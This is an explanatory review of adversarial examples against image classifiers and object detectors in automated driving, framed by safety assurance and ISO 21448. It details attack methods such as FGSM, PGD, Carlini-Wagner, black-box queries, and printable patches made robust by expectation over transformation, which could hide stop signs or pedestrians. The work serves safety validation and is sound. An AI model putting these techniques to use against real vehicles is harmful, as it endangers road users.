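# Adversarial examples in the safety validation of automated driving: what they show about learned features and whether they matter on the road

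## Adversarial examples and the safety question they raise for automated driving

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a neural network give a wrong output, although a person still reads it correctly. Neural networks are programs whose parameters are adjusted by training on many labelled examples. Automated vehicles use them to find pedestrians, other vehicles, lanes and traffic signs in camera images, so a wrong output can cause a driving error.

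Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs by amounts too small to notice, about 0.0065 on average on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The image classifier AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their illustration as an ostrich.

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) give a reason why adversarial examples matter for safety as well as security. The examples show that a network can give learned features the wrong relevance in its decisions, which is a concern whether or not anybody attacks a car. How much this matters on the road depends on what the car does with the network's output and on what a safety argument has to prove.

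### What counts as an adversarial example

Definitions of adversarial examples differ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes one as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) require only a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. They mention neither the size of the change nor a human observer. Burton and colleagues add that the network gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

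In road traffic, the sensible test for an adversarial example is whether a person would still read it correctly. A definition that required changes to be invisible would exclude a stop sign with a few stickers on it, even though any driver would still stop.

Random noise reduces accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, even when the noise is larger. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of two small networks to 0%, but the same networks made no errors on digits with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. When the noise reached a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

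In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why random noise has so little effect on a network's output. A network multiplies pixel values by weights and adds up the results. Random changes raise this sum about as often as they lower it, so their expected effect is zero, whereas an adversarial change pushes every pixel in the harmful direction. With 10,000 pixels and weights of equal size, changing each pixel by one unit shifts the sum by 10,000 units if the changes are aligned, but typically by about 100 if they are random. Training on noisy images does not help much either. Digit classifiers that Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise training.

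An ordinary error is a wrong output on an input that nobody designed to cause one. Every network makes some, and one of the two small networks above mislabelled 1.64% of ordinary test digits. According to Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits, so a large test set may contain none. Vassilev and colleagues accordingly exclude ordinary errors from the field.

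On the road, adversarial examples are harder to separate from ordinary errors. Some ordinary errors are ones a person would also make, such as misreading a sign behind thick fog. Others come from natural adversarial inputs, which nobody designed and which a person reads easily but the network gets wrong. A safety engineer who expects no attackers would still worry about these.

Jamming affects the sensor itself. A strong light aimed at a camera, or radio noise aimed at a radar, destroys the measurement, and a person looking at the recording could make out no more than the network can. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish an "integrity violation", in which the system produces the output that the attacker wants, from an "availability breakdown", in which people lose timely and reliable access to its output. Adversarial examples are integrity violations, and jamming is closer to an availability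 breakdown. A car also has a fair chance of detecting that its camera delivers only white, whereas an adversarial example can be a sharp, well-exposed image.

### What the networks compute

An image classifier is a function f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k} that assigns one of k fixed labels to an image with m pixel values. To do this, it computes features, which are functions of the input that the network uses for its output. For instance, a feature might respond to red areas with straight edges. A feature's relevance is how much it contributes to the output, and the relevance is wrong when it departs from what the designers intended the decision to be based on. Most features come from training rather than from the designers' choices, and people can seldom interpret them.

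The last step of a classifier usually applies a formula called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Raw scores of 4 for "stop", 1 for "speed limit" and 0 for "yield" become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) caution against reading the 0.936 as a 93.6% chance that the sign is a stop sign, because the calculation assumes that the world contains only the listed classes. Adversarial examples show how far off this reading can be. In the tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, the network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

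Driving needs more than one label per image, so automated vehicles rely mostly on object detectors. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, size, class and score. Software then discards boxes with low scores and merges boxes that overlap on the same object. The detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, pick the wrong class or put the box in the wrong place.

### From sensor to brake

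A conventional driving system works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) deliver raw data many times a second. Perception networks turn each frame into a list of objects. A tracker links these lists over time, so that the system treats a pedestrian who appears in successive frames as one moving person. A fusion component combines what the different sensors report. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller converts this plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

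Some developers instead train one network end to end, from sensor data to driving commands. Burton and colleagues note that this makes safety work harder, because the requirement on such a network becomes as abstract as "avoid collisions", which engineers struggle to turn into measurable criteria.

Later stages can compensate for a perception error or pass it on. At 50 km/h, with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a car moves about 46 cm between frames, so a tracker that keeps estimating a pedestrian's position through one missed frame loses almost nothing. If the detector misses the pedestrian for a full second, the car travels about 14 metres in that time. Studies of adversarial examples therefore report two different kinds of result. The component-level success rate is the share of frames or images in which an attack fools one perception network. A system-level effect is a change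 in what the vehicle does, such as running a stop sign or colliding. A high component-level success rate does not guarantee a system-level effect.

Perception errors matter most in critical driving situations, where they leave little time or distance to avoid harm. One design assumption that Burton and colleagues give as an example is that the car can still react when it detects a person only 10 metres ahead. Ignoring reaction time, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 4.3 metres from 30 km/h and about 12 metres from 50 km/h, so detection at 10 metres is early enough at the lower speed but too late at the higher one.

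### How engineers argue that a vehicle is safe

Safety validation means showing that a vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable. The established standard for road vehicles, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a software fault. But a network may fail to detect a stop sign even when every part works as built, because its function is not good enough for that input. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this kind of hazard and calls the underlying shortcoming a functional insufficiency. It lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes, and adds that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

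In this standard's model, harm arises through a chain of events. A triggering condition in the driving scene activates a functional insufficiency in some component. The component then gives a wrong output, which may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously. Abrecht and colleagues, engineers at the car supplier Bosch, work through the chain for a stop sign, once with an attacker and once without.

| Link in the chain | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
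|---|---|---|
| Source of the insufficiency | The network is brittle: input changes that leave the meaning intact can change its output a great deal | The training data contained no similar signs |
| Triggering condition | An adversarial patch, that is, a specially designed pattern, in the scene | A sign of a kind that the network has not met before |
| Wrong output | The network misses the stop sign | The network does not recognise the sign |
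| Hazardous behaviour | The car may fail to stop | The car may fail to stop |

Misclassifying a sign does not always create a hazard. If the network mistakes the unfamiliar sign for another sign that also requires a stop, the car still stops.

The standard may not cover the version with the patch, because its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and a person who sticks a patch on a sign is arguably such a threat. But the brittleness behind the error is still a property of the product, and Abrecht and colleagues say that illumination, weather and sensor noise may expose it without an attacker.

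Engineers show that they have dealt with such chains by writing an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Many draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, publishes the notation's standard.

In this notation, a rectangle holds a goal, a claim such as "the detector finds stop signs reliably in daylight". A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning by which several smaller goals support a larger one. A circle refers to a piece of evidence, such as a test report. Other symbols give the context in which a claim holds, the reasons for its wording, and the assumptions that the author deliberately leaves unproven. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and no claim may support itself,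 either directly or through other claims. The SCSC stresses that the notation only records an argument and that the reader must judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

### The assurance case of 2017

When Burton and colleagues wrote their paper, ISO 21448 was still being developed, and they expected it to concentrate on driver assistance. Their paper dealt with highly automated driving, where the driver's hands are off the wheel and the system cannot simply switch itself off when something fails. They thought ISO 26262 was still necessary but poorly suited to machine learning. Its checks include coding guidelines and measurements of how much code the tests run, which give no insight into a function that consists of large matrices of numbers. So they set out to build the safety argument from first principles. Their example is a convolutional network, then the usual type for images, that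 detects objects for a collision-avoidance system.

The top goal, G1, claims that the residual risk from functional insufficiencies in the object detector is acceptable. This claim is meaningful only against a set of requirements, and the paper gives a template for one: locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a false-negative rate X3 (missed persons) and a false-positive rate X4 (detections of persons who aren't there). The values may depend on the car's speed or the time left before a collision. G1 also rests on assumptions about which objects occur in the environment and how often, about the quality of the input (for example, that the camera resolves a person at 100 metres), and about whether the chosen kind of network can meet the requirements.

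The strategy beneath G1 is to make a claim about each known cause of insufficiency in machine learning, which gives five sub-goals.

- **G2:** The developers have defined the operating environment well, and the training data reflect it. Training data take the place of a written specification here, so whatever they lack, the network may fail to learn. Dangerous situations are scarce in them because such situations are rare, or too risky to record.
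- **G3:** The function copes with change in its environment. Vehicles and pedestrians look different over the years, and human drivers adjust their habits once automated cars share the road.
- **G4:** The function behaves uniformly over critical classes of situations. Adversarial examples belong here.
- **G5:** The function tolerates differences between the computers that trained it and the computer in the car. Image filters or buffers may differ, and the network may have come to depend on some hidden property of the training set-up.
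- **G6:** The function tolerates changes to the system around it, such as a new lens or a different mounting height for the camera. An update must also keep every situation safe that the previous version handled safely, even if average performance goes up.

Burton and colleagues say that this illustration is not a complete safety case. They then propose kinds of evidence and expect each sub-goal to need more than one kind.

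The first group of methods addresses coverage of the training data, which includes the volume of data, the scenarios engineers already know to be critical, and efforts to reduce the number of critical combinations nobody has thought of. A second group tries to explain the trained network. Saliency maps, for example, mark the parts of an image that most influenced the result, so a reviewer can see whether a detection depended on the pedestrian or on the pavement behind her. Uncertainty estimates can reveal kinds of input on which the network performs inconsistently, and later stages of the system can take these estimates into account.

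The paper strongly emphasizes black-box tests, which examine outputs without looking inside the network. These range from systematically chosen images, some of them synthetic, to trials with whole vehicles. The paper argues that test driving alone is not enough, because no development phase is long enough to accumulate the necessary hours. Other checks run while the car drives. An object in one frame should still be there in the next, radar or lidar should confirm what the camera network reports, and a monitor can compare the objects the car meets with the assumptions made at design time.

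This list supports G4 less than it appears to. None of the proposals mentions adversarial examples as a test, and the closest is a proposal to combine synthetic, real and manipulated real images. Saliency maps bear directly on relevance, but the paper proposes them for manual plausibility checks, and people can inspect only a limited number of images. Burton and colleagues say that checks across frames can catch insufficiencies that appear spontaneously in individual frames, but a patch stays on its sign during the whole approach. Abrecht and colleagues point out that uncertainty estimates produced by a network are prone to the same generalisation errors as the network's other outputs.

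### What G4 claims about adversarial examples

Uniform behaviour means roughly that situations that are similar for driving should lead to similar outputs. If two pedestrians stand at the same distance in the same light, the detector should find both, whatever the pattern on their coats. An adversarial example blatantly violates this. Burton and colleagues make three claims about adversarial examples, which differed considerably in how much support they had in 2017.

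They concede that it is unclear how far adversarial examples could occur naturally, or whether anyone would exploit them maliciously. These two questions need separate evidence. Goodfellow and colleagues called such inputs "unlikely to occur naturally", but they said this in passing while describing a training method and did not investigate it. Whether anyone would exploit them depends on what attackers want and what works against a real car. Vassilev and colleagues write in their introduction that adversarial perturbations have caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes, but they do not distinguish researchers' demonstrations from attacks in traffic.

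Burton and colleagues are more definite about features. They say adversarial examples are useful for demonstrating that a network can learn features which are then "assigned an incorrect relevance". They cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who took earlier results to suggest that classifiers with excellent test scores "are not learning the true underlying concepts", and compared them to a Potemkin village that holds up on natural data but turns out to be fake elsewhere. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred this from wrong outputs, which is weaker evidence than measuring what individual features contribute. They also attribute adversarial examples to very many tiny changes adding up to a large one, which does not obviously require a mistaken concept anywhere in the network. Still, Burton and colleagues claim only that features can be assigned an incorrect relevance, and one clear case would be enough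 to show that. Showing that this is common, or that it causes failures on ordinary roads, would take much more evidence.

In practice, engineers should find an argument for minimising the probability of such behaviour, especially in critical driving situations. Attack results don't provide this probability, because an attack searches for a bad input near a given image without estimating how often a car will meet a similar one. A detector that researchers can fool in 90% of their attempts might fail in traffic every day or once in ten million kilometres. The requirements under G1, however, are rates. To relate attack results to these rates, engineers would need to know how often comparable inputs occur on the road, or have a guarantee that covers every permitted change to an input. Without either, they would have to show that tracking, fusion and braking prevent the error from causing harm.

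## How adversarial examples are generated

Two groups of researchers worked out the basic method in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. They started from a malicious file and changed it step by step in the direction that most reduced the classifier's malware score, keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They aimed for a very low score rather than one just under the threshold, because a defender could catch a borderline file by adjusting the threshold slightly.

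Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, which took a lot of computing time. Later methods are faster or find smaller changes, but nearly all solve a version of the same problem.

### The optimisation problem

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the output is wrong. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

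max J(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, δ the change to the image and J the loss. S, the set of changes the attacker may make, usually contains every δ whose size, measured by some norm, is at most the perturbation budget ε. The changed image must also be valid, with every value between 0 and 1.

For classifiers, the usual loss is the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the softmax output for the correct label. In the earlier stop-sign example, with raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, p is 0.936 and the loss is 0.07. If an attack changes the scores to 2, 3 and 0, p falls to 0.26, the loss rises to 1.35 and the network classifies the sign as "speed limit".

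An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a wrong label chosen in advance. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these "error-generic" and "error-specific" attacks. For driving, a targeted attack is often the more informative test because a safety engineer can choose the label with the worst consequences. An untargeted attack may produce a wrong label that doesn't change the car's behaviour.

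### What the norms measure

Three norms are common in this research. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define them as follows.

| Norm | What it measures | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | The number of pixels that change | How much each of them changes |
| L₂ | The square root of the sum of the squared changes | Whether the change consists of a few large differences or many small ones |
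| L∞ | The largest change to any single value | How many values change |

None of these distance metrics matches human perception well. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by 2/255, or two levels on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, gives an L₂ distance of about 3.0, and hardly anyone would notice. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L₂ distance of only 1.7, although the speck may be visible. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric captures perceptual similarity perfectly, and leave the search for a better one to future work.

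The mismatch between pixel distance and what a driver perceives is larger on the road. A shadow across a sign, a lower sun or a camera that has shifted slightly in its mount can change thousands of pixel values by far more than 2/255, yet a driver still reads the sign easily. A network that withstands every change within an L∞ limit of 2/255 may therefore fail under any of these conditions. A sticker covers few pixels, so it is small in L₀, but it can be as large as possible in L∞.

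### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how each parameter affects the loss, can also compute the effect of each pixel value. These effects form the gradient ∇ₓJ. The attacker keeps only their signs, then raises each pixel value by ε where the sign is positive and lowers it by ε where the sign is negative. Finally, the attacker clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. The attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

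In their best-known illustration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by altering pixels by ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. Handwritten digits need a larger change. At ε = 0.25, a simple classifier with no hidden layers misread 99.9% of altered MNIST digits, which people could still read because the digits are almost pure black and white.

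### Why so many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain these results by linearity: as in the earlier comparison with random noise, aligned changes add up and random ones mostly cancel. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 2/255, or about 0.0078, changing one value shifts the score by 0.000078, which is negligible. But the fast gradient sign method matches each change to the sign of its weight, so the whole score moves by

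150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

If the signs of the changes are random, the shift has a standard deviation of only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.03.

The aligned change is 388 times as large as one standard deviation of the random change, even though no pixel value moves further than it does in the random case. For comparison, the stop sign's score was 3 higher than the next label's.

The factor of 388 is the square root of the number of values in the image, because aligned shifts grow in proportion to the number of values, while random ones grow only with its square root. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so with the same weights and the same ε, the aligned change would shift the score by just 0.06 and random changes would shift it by about 0.002. Real networks do not keep the same weights for larger images. If the weights shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of values, random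 noise would have the same effect at every image size, but the aligned shift would still grow with that square root.

Neural networks are not linear, so the argument applies only if their scores are almost linear near an image. Two sets of measurements suggest that they are. Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε for one digit and plotted the scores, which formed lines with long straight sections. Carlini and Wagner followed a straight line from each of 1,000 test images to its adversarial version and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

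*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. In the paper's measurements, they lay on different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more bends than random directions did. Small shifts can still add up, because that requires only that the score rise steadily overall, which it can do despite many bends. But this does not explain why training produces such directions. Other accounts attribute them to the features or the training data.

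### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the slope only at the original image, so one large step can overshoot. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the fast gradient sign method's error rates on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, stayed at about 63–69% for every budget ε from 2 to 32 brightness levels.

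Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π is a projection that moves the image back to the nearest permitted one. For an L∞ budget, this means clipping each value separately. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel value of 100 goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient stays positive, and a further step to 110 is clipped back to 108. If the gradient then becomes negative because other pixels have changed, the value goes down again.

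PGD can end at a local maximum, where no small step increases the loss even though a larger loss exists elsewhere within the budget. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. They conjecture that no other attack based on gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated larger maxima may exist.

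### The Carlini-Wagner objective

PGD fixes the budget and maximises the loss. Carlini and Wagner fix the wrong label instead and look for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. For the L₂ norm, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Zᵢ is the raw score of label i, before softmax, and t is the target label. When κ = 0, f is how far the highest-scoring other label leads the target, and it reaches zero when their scores are equal. If "stop" has the highest score, 4, and the target, "speed limit", scores 1, f starts at 3. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident error.

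The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing a wrong label. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and keeps its correct label, while too large a value produces a wrong label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value in 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps each. They keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w.

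Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the objective function f. Cross-entropy, which earlier researchers had used most, did worst and needed changes about three times as large as the best version did. With a better objective, they could make a large ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. They also tested defensive distillation, a training method that its developers had reported cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of the images. The earlier attacks had failed because they were weak, and a safety argument that relied on them would have overstated the network's robustness.

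### Attacks without access to the network

The attacks described so far are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which a black-box attacker cannot do. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) distinguishes black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees the network's scores, sees only its final decision, or prepares the input on another network.

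The last option relies on transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. The attacker trains a surrogate network on similar data, uses white-box methods to create adversarial examples for it, and then tries them on the target. Biggio and colleagues recommend labelling the surrogate's training data with the target's predictions where possible, so that the surrogate also learns the target's mistakes. Carlini and Wagner found that examples made with a large κ transferred even to distilled networks, and they argue that anyone proposing a defence should have to show that it prevents transfer.

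Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to linearity too. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one network's weights is roughly aligned with another's. To test this, they made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both misclassified a digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the deep network and a radial basis function network, which responds mainly to inputs close to stored patterns and is much less linear. Linearity may therefore explain much of the agreement, but there must be another cause for the rest.

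An attacker who sees the scores can estimate the gradient by slightly raising each pixel value in turn and measuring how the scores change. For 150,528 values, that takes more than 150,000 queries for a single step. Practical methods use fewer queries, for instance by measuring the change along randomly chosen directions. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) offers such an estimate from a fixed number of predictions. Other methods don't use the gradient. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly chosen square areas of the image and keeps the changes that increase the loss. When the attacker sees only the final label, a common approach is to start from an image that the network already misclassifies and move it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong.

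These methods are hard for an outsider to use on a car because cars don't normally display their perception scores. A manufacturer can run white-box attacks on its own networks, but a supplier may deliver a network without its parameters, which limits the manufacturer's test engineers to black-box attacks.

### Standard suites for measuring robustness

Researchers measure a classifier's resistance by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which the attack finds no adversarial example within the budget. This figure is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could find adversarial examples that this one missed.

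*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how PGD can overstate robustness. One cause is its fixed step size, which suits only some networks. Another is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all raw scores by ten never changes which label wins, but it turns the stop sign's 4, 1 and 0 into 40, 10 and 0. The output for "stop" is then so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1 at ordinary numerical precision, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD has no direction to follow, so the network looks robust. Croce and Hein found a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value for this reason. Dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

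Their remedy is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** starts with a large step and halves it when progress slows, then continues from the best image found so far.
- **APGD with a ratio loss** divides the lead of the correct label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores (in a slightly modified form for targeted attacks), so multiplying all scores by ten has no effect.
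- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries per image and uses no gradients, so it still works when gradients are uninformative.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

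AutoAttack became the common standard for image classifiers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench had used it to score more than 120 defences. The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy for each defence, so it can include results from stronger attacks. An AutoAttack score covers only part of what an engineer needs for a driving system. The suite tests whether a perturbation within a norm budget changes a classifier's label, whereas a perception network in a car has to find objects from many distances and angles.

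### Attacking an object detector

A detector outputs many candidate boxes, so the attacker needs a different loss. In a hiding attack, which makes a real object go undetected, the loss must cover every candidate box on the object. Suppose ten overlapping boxes cover a pedestrian and the software discards boxes with scores below 0.5. Lowering nine of the scores to 0.1 does not hide the pedestrian if the tenth stays at 0.6. Attackers can therefore minimise the highest score or the sum of all the scores. An appearing attack, which makes the detector report a false object, needs only one box to pass the threshold, but that box must also have a plausible position and size for later stages to accept it.

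The step that discards and merges boxes involves yes-or-no decisions, which provide no useful gradient. An attacker can avoid this problem by applying the loss to the boxes before that step. *Wild Patterns* describes a more general solution for models without gradients, in which the attacker targets a differentiable surrogate.

### Patches

Nobody outside the car can adjust each pixel of its camera image by 2/255, but anyone can stick something on a sign. A patch attack therefore confines the change to one region and allows any colours inside it:

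x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p.

M is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and p is the pattern. The attacker optimises p with the same gradient steps as before. The budget is now the area of the patch, and the pattern can be obvious to passers-by, provided they can still read the sign.

In the linear example, a patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of the image and contains 7,500 values. If each value changes by 0.5 in the harmful direction, the score moves by 7,500 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 37.5, which is more than three times as far as it moves when the faint change is spread over the whole image.

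The camera sees a patch in many frames and against many backgrounds, so a pattern optimised for one photograph is of little use. The general solution is to optimise one change for many images at once. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a version of PGD that does this by averaging the loss over a set of images, or over a random sample of the set at each step if the set is large.

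### Expectation over transformation

A printed pattern also has to survive the camera. Small rotations or changes of scale often make a standard adversarial example harmless, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) recounts that some researchers therefore dismissed physical attacks as infeasible. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded by including these changes in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation or EOT, maximises

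E[log P(target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))],

where t is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change in brightness, and E is the average over all transformations that the attacker has chosen to consider. The first term rewards patterns that the network assigns to the target label after the transformation. The second penalises visible differences d between the transformed images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

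The attacker cannot compute the average exactly, so they estimate it by sampling. At each step, they draw a batch of transformations, apply them to the current pattern, compute the gradient for each resulting image and move the pattern in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 for three-dimensional objects. For objects to be printed, they allowed any rotation, brightness between half and double the original and, because their 3D printer reproduced colours poorly, colour errors of up to 30% per channel. They then photographed a printed turtle 100 times from different viewpoints, and a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2.

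Brown and colleagues, whom Athalye and colleagues cite, used EOT to make a patch that causes a chosen error when placed in any scene. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack that extends the method to Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions likely to contain an object and then classifies each one. The attack averages over the proposed regions much as it does over camera views.

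EOT does not guarantee that an adversarial example will work from views outside the chosen range, and Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range generally requires a more visible change. Their camera distances varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car approaches a sign from 60 metres to 10 metres, the distance changes by a factor of six. At 60 metres the sign fills 1/36 of the image area it fills at 10 metres, so fine details of the pattern disappear.

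A high average success rate also doesn't show when a pattern fails, and the timing can determine whether the car stops. A pattern that works in 80% of frames may fail in every fifth frame throughout the approach, which could give a tracker enough detections to keep the sign on its list. Or it may fail only in the last few metres, where the car detects the sign too late to stop.

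## What theory says about features and vulnerability

A successful attack does not show why the network gave a wrong output. One possible cause is the incorrect feature relevance that Burton and colleagues describe. Theorists have proposed other causes, some of which could make a network vulnerable even if all its features were sensible.

### Two meanings of "wrong"

Suppose a pedestrian detector responds to a speck that happened to appear in several training photographs of pedestrians. This feature is uninformative because it does not predict whether a new image contains a pedestrian. Engineers can often notice this problem because the network does worse on test images than on training images.

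Suppose a pedestrian detector responds to zebra crossings. Pedestrians are more common there, so the feature predicts the label on test images too. But it is unintended, because the designers wanted the detector to rely on the person. A test set recorded on similar streets won't reveal the problem, which appears only when somebody crosses the road away from a zebra crossing. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes such features as shortcut correlations that may break when deployment conditions change.

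"Incorrect relevance" could mean that a network relies on uninformative features or that it relies on unintended features that do predict the label, and the remedies differ. More training data of the same kind makes a network less likely to learn uninformative features, but it does not train a network to drop an unintended feature that keeps predicting the label.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that adversarial changes, which usually look like noise to people, exploit features that help to predict labels on natural data. According to the paper, people may miss these features because human eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. People do not always miss them, however. In an experiment the paper recounts, people guessed, well above chance, which labels computers would give to most of the adversarial images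 they saw.

### Useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give definitions that make the discussion more precise. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale every feature f so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

which means that it agrees with the label on average. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees after the worst permitted change to each input:

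E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if the second condition fails for every γ ≥ 0, so an attacker can make it negatively correlated with the correct label. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks therefore learn to rely on non-robust features, which makes them vulnerable.

Under these definitions, whether a feature is robust does not depend on what the designers intended. A zebra crossing is large and has strong contrast, so changing each pixel value by two levels out of 255 will not hide it. It can be a robustly useful feature for detecting pedestrians even if the designers did not intend the detector to use it, and attacks with a small perturbation budget are a poor way to discover that the detector depends on it. Conversely, a pedestrian at night may be only five levels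 brighter than the road behind her. An attacker with a budget of eight levels can erase her outline, so the outline is non-robust even though the designers wanted the network to use it. A person might also miss her in the altered image, which would then not count as an adversarial example.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, vulnerability can have other causes, and they cite adversarial examples built by Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features. Second, their definitions are loose enough that a useful, robust feature combined with a useless, easily changed one can count as useful and non-robust. They argue that their experiments rule out such combinations as the explanation for their results.

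### A model with 10,000 weak features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple model in which useful features make a classifier vulnerable. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with a probability of, say, 95% and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

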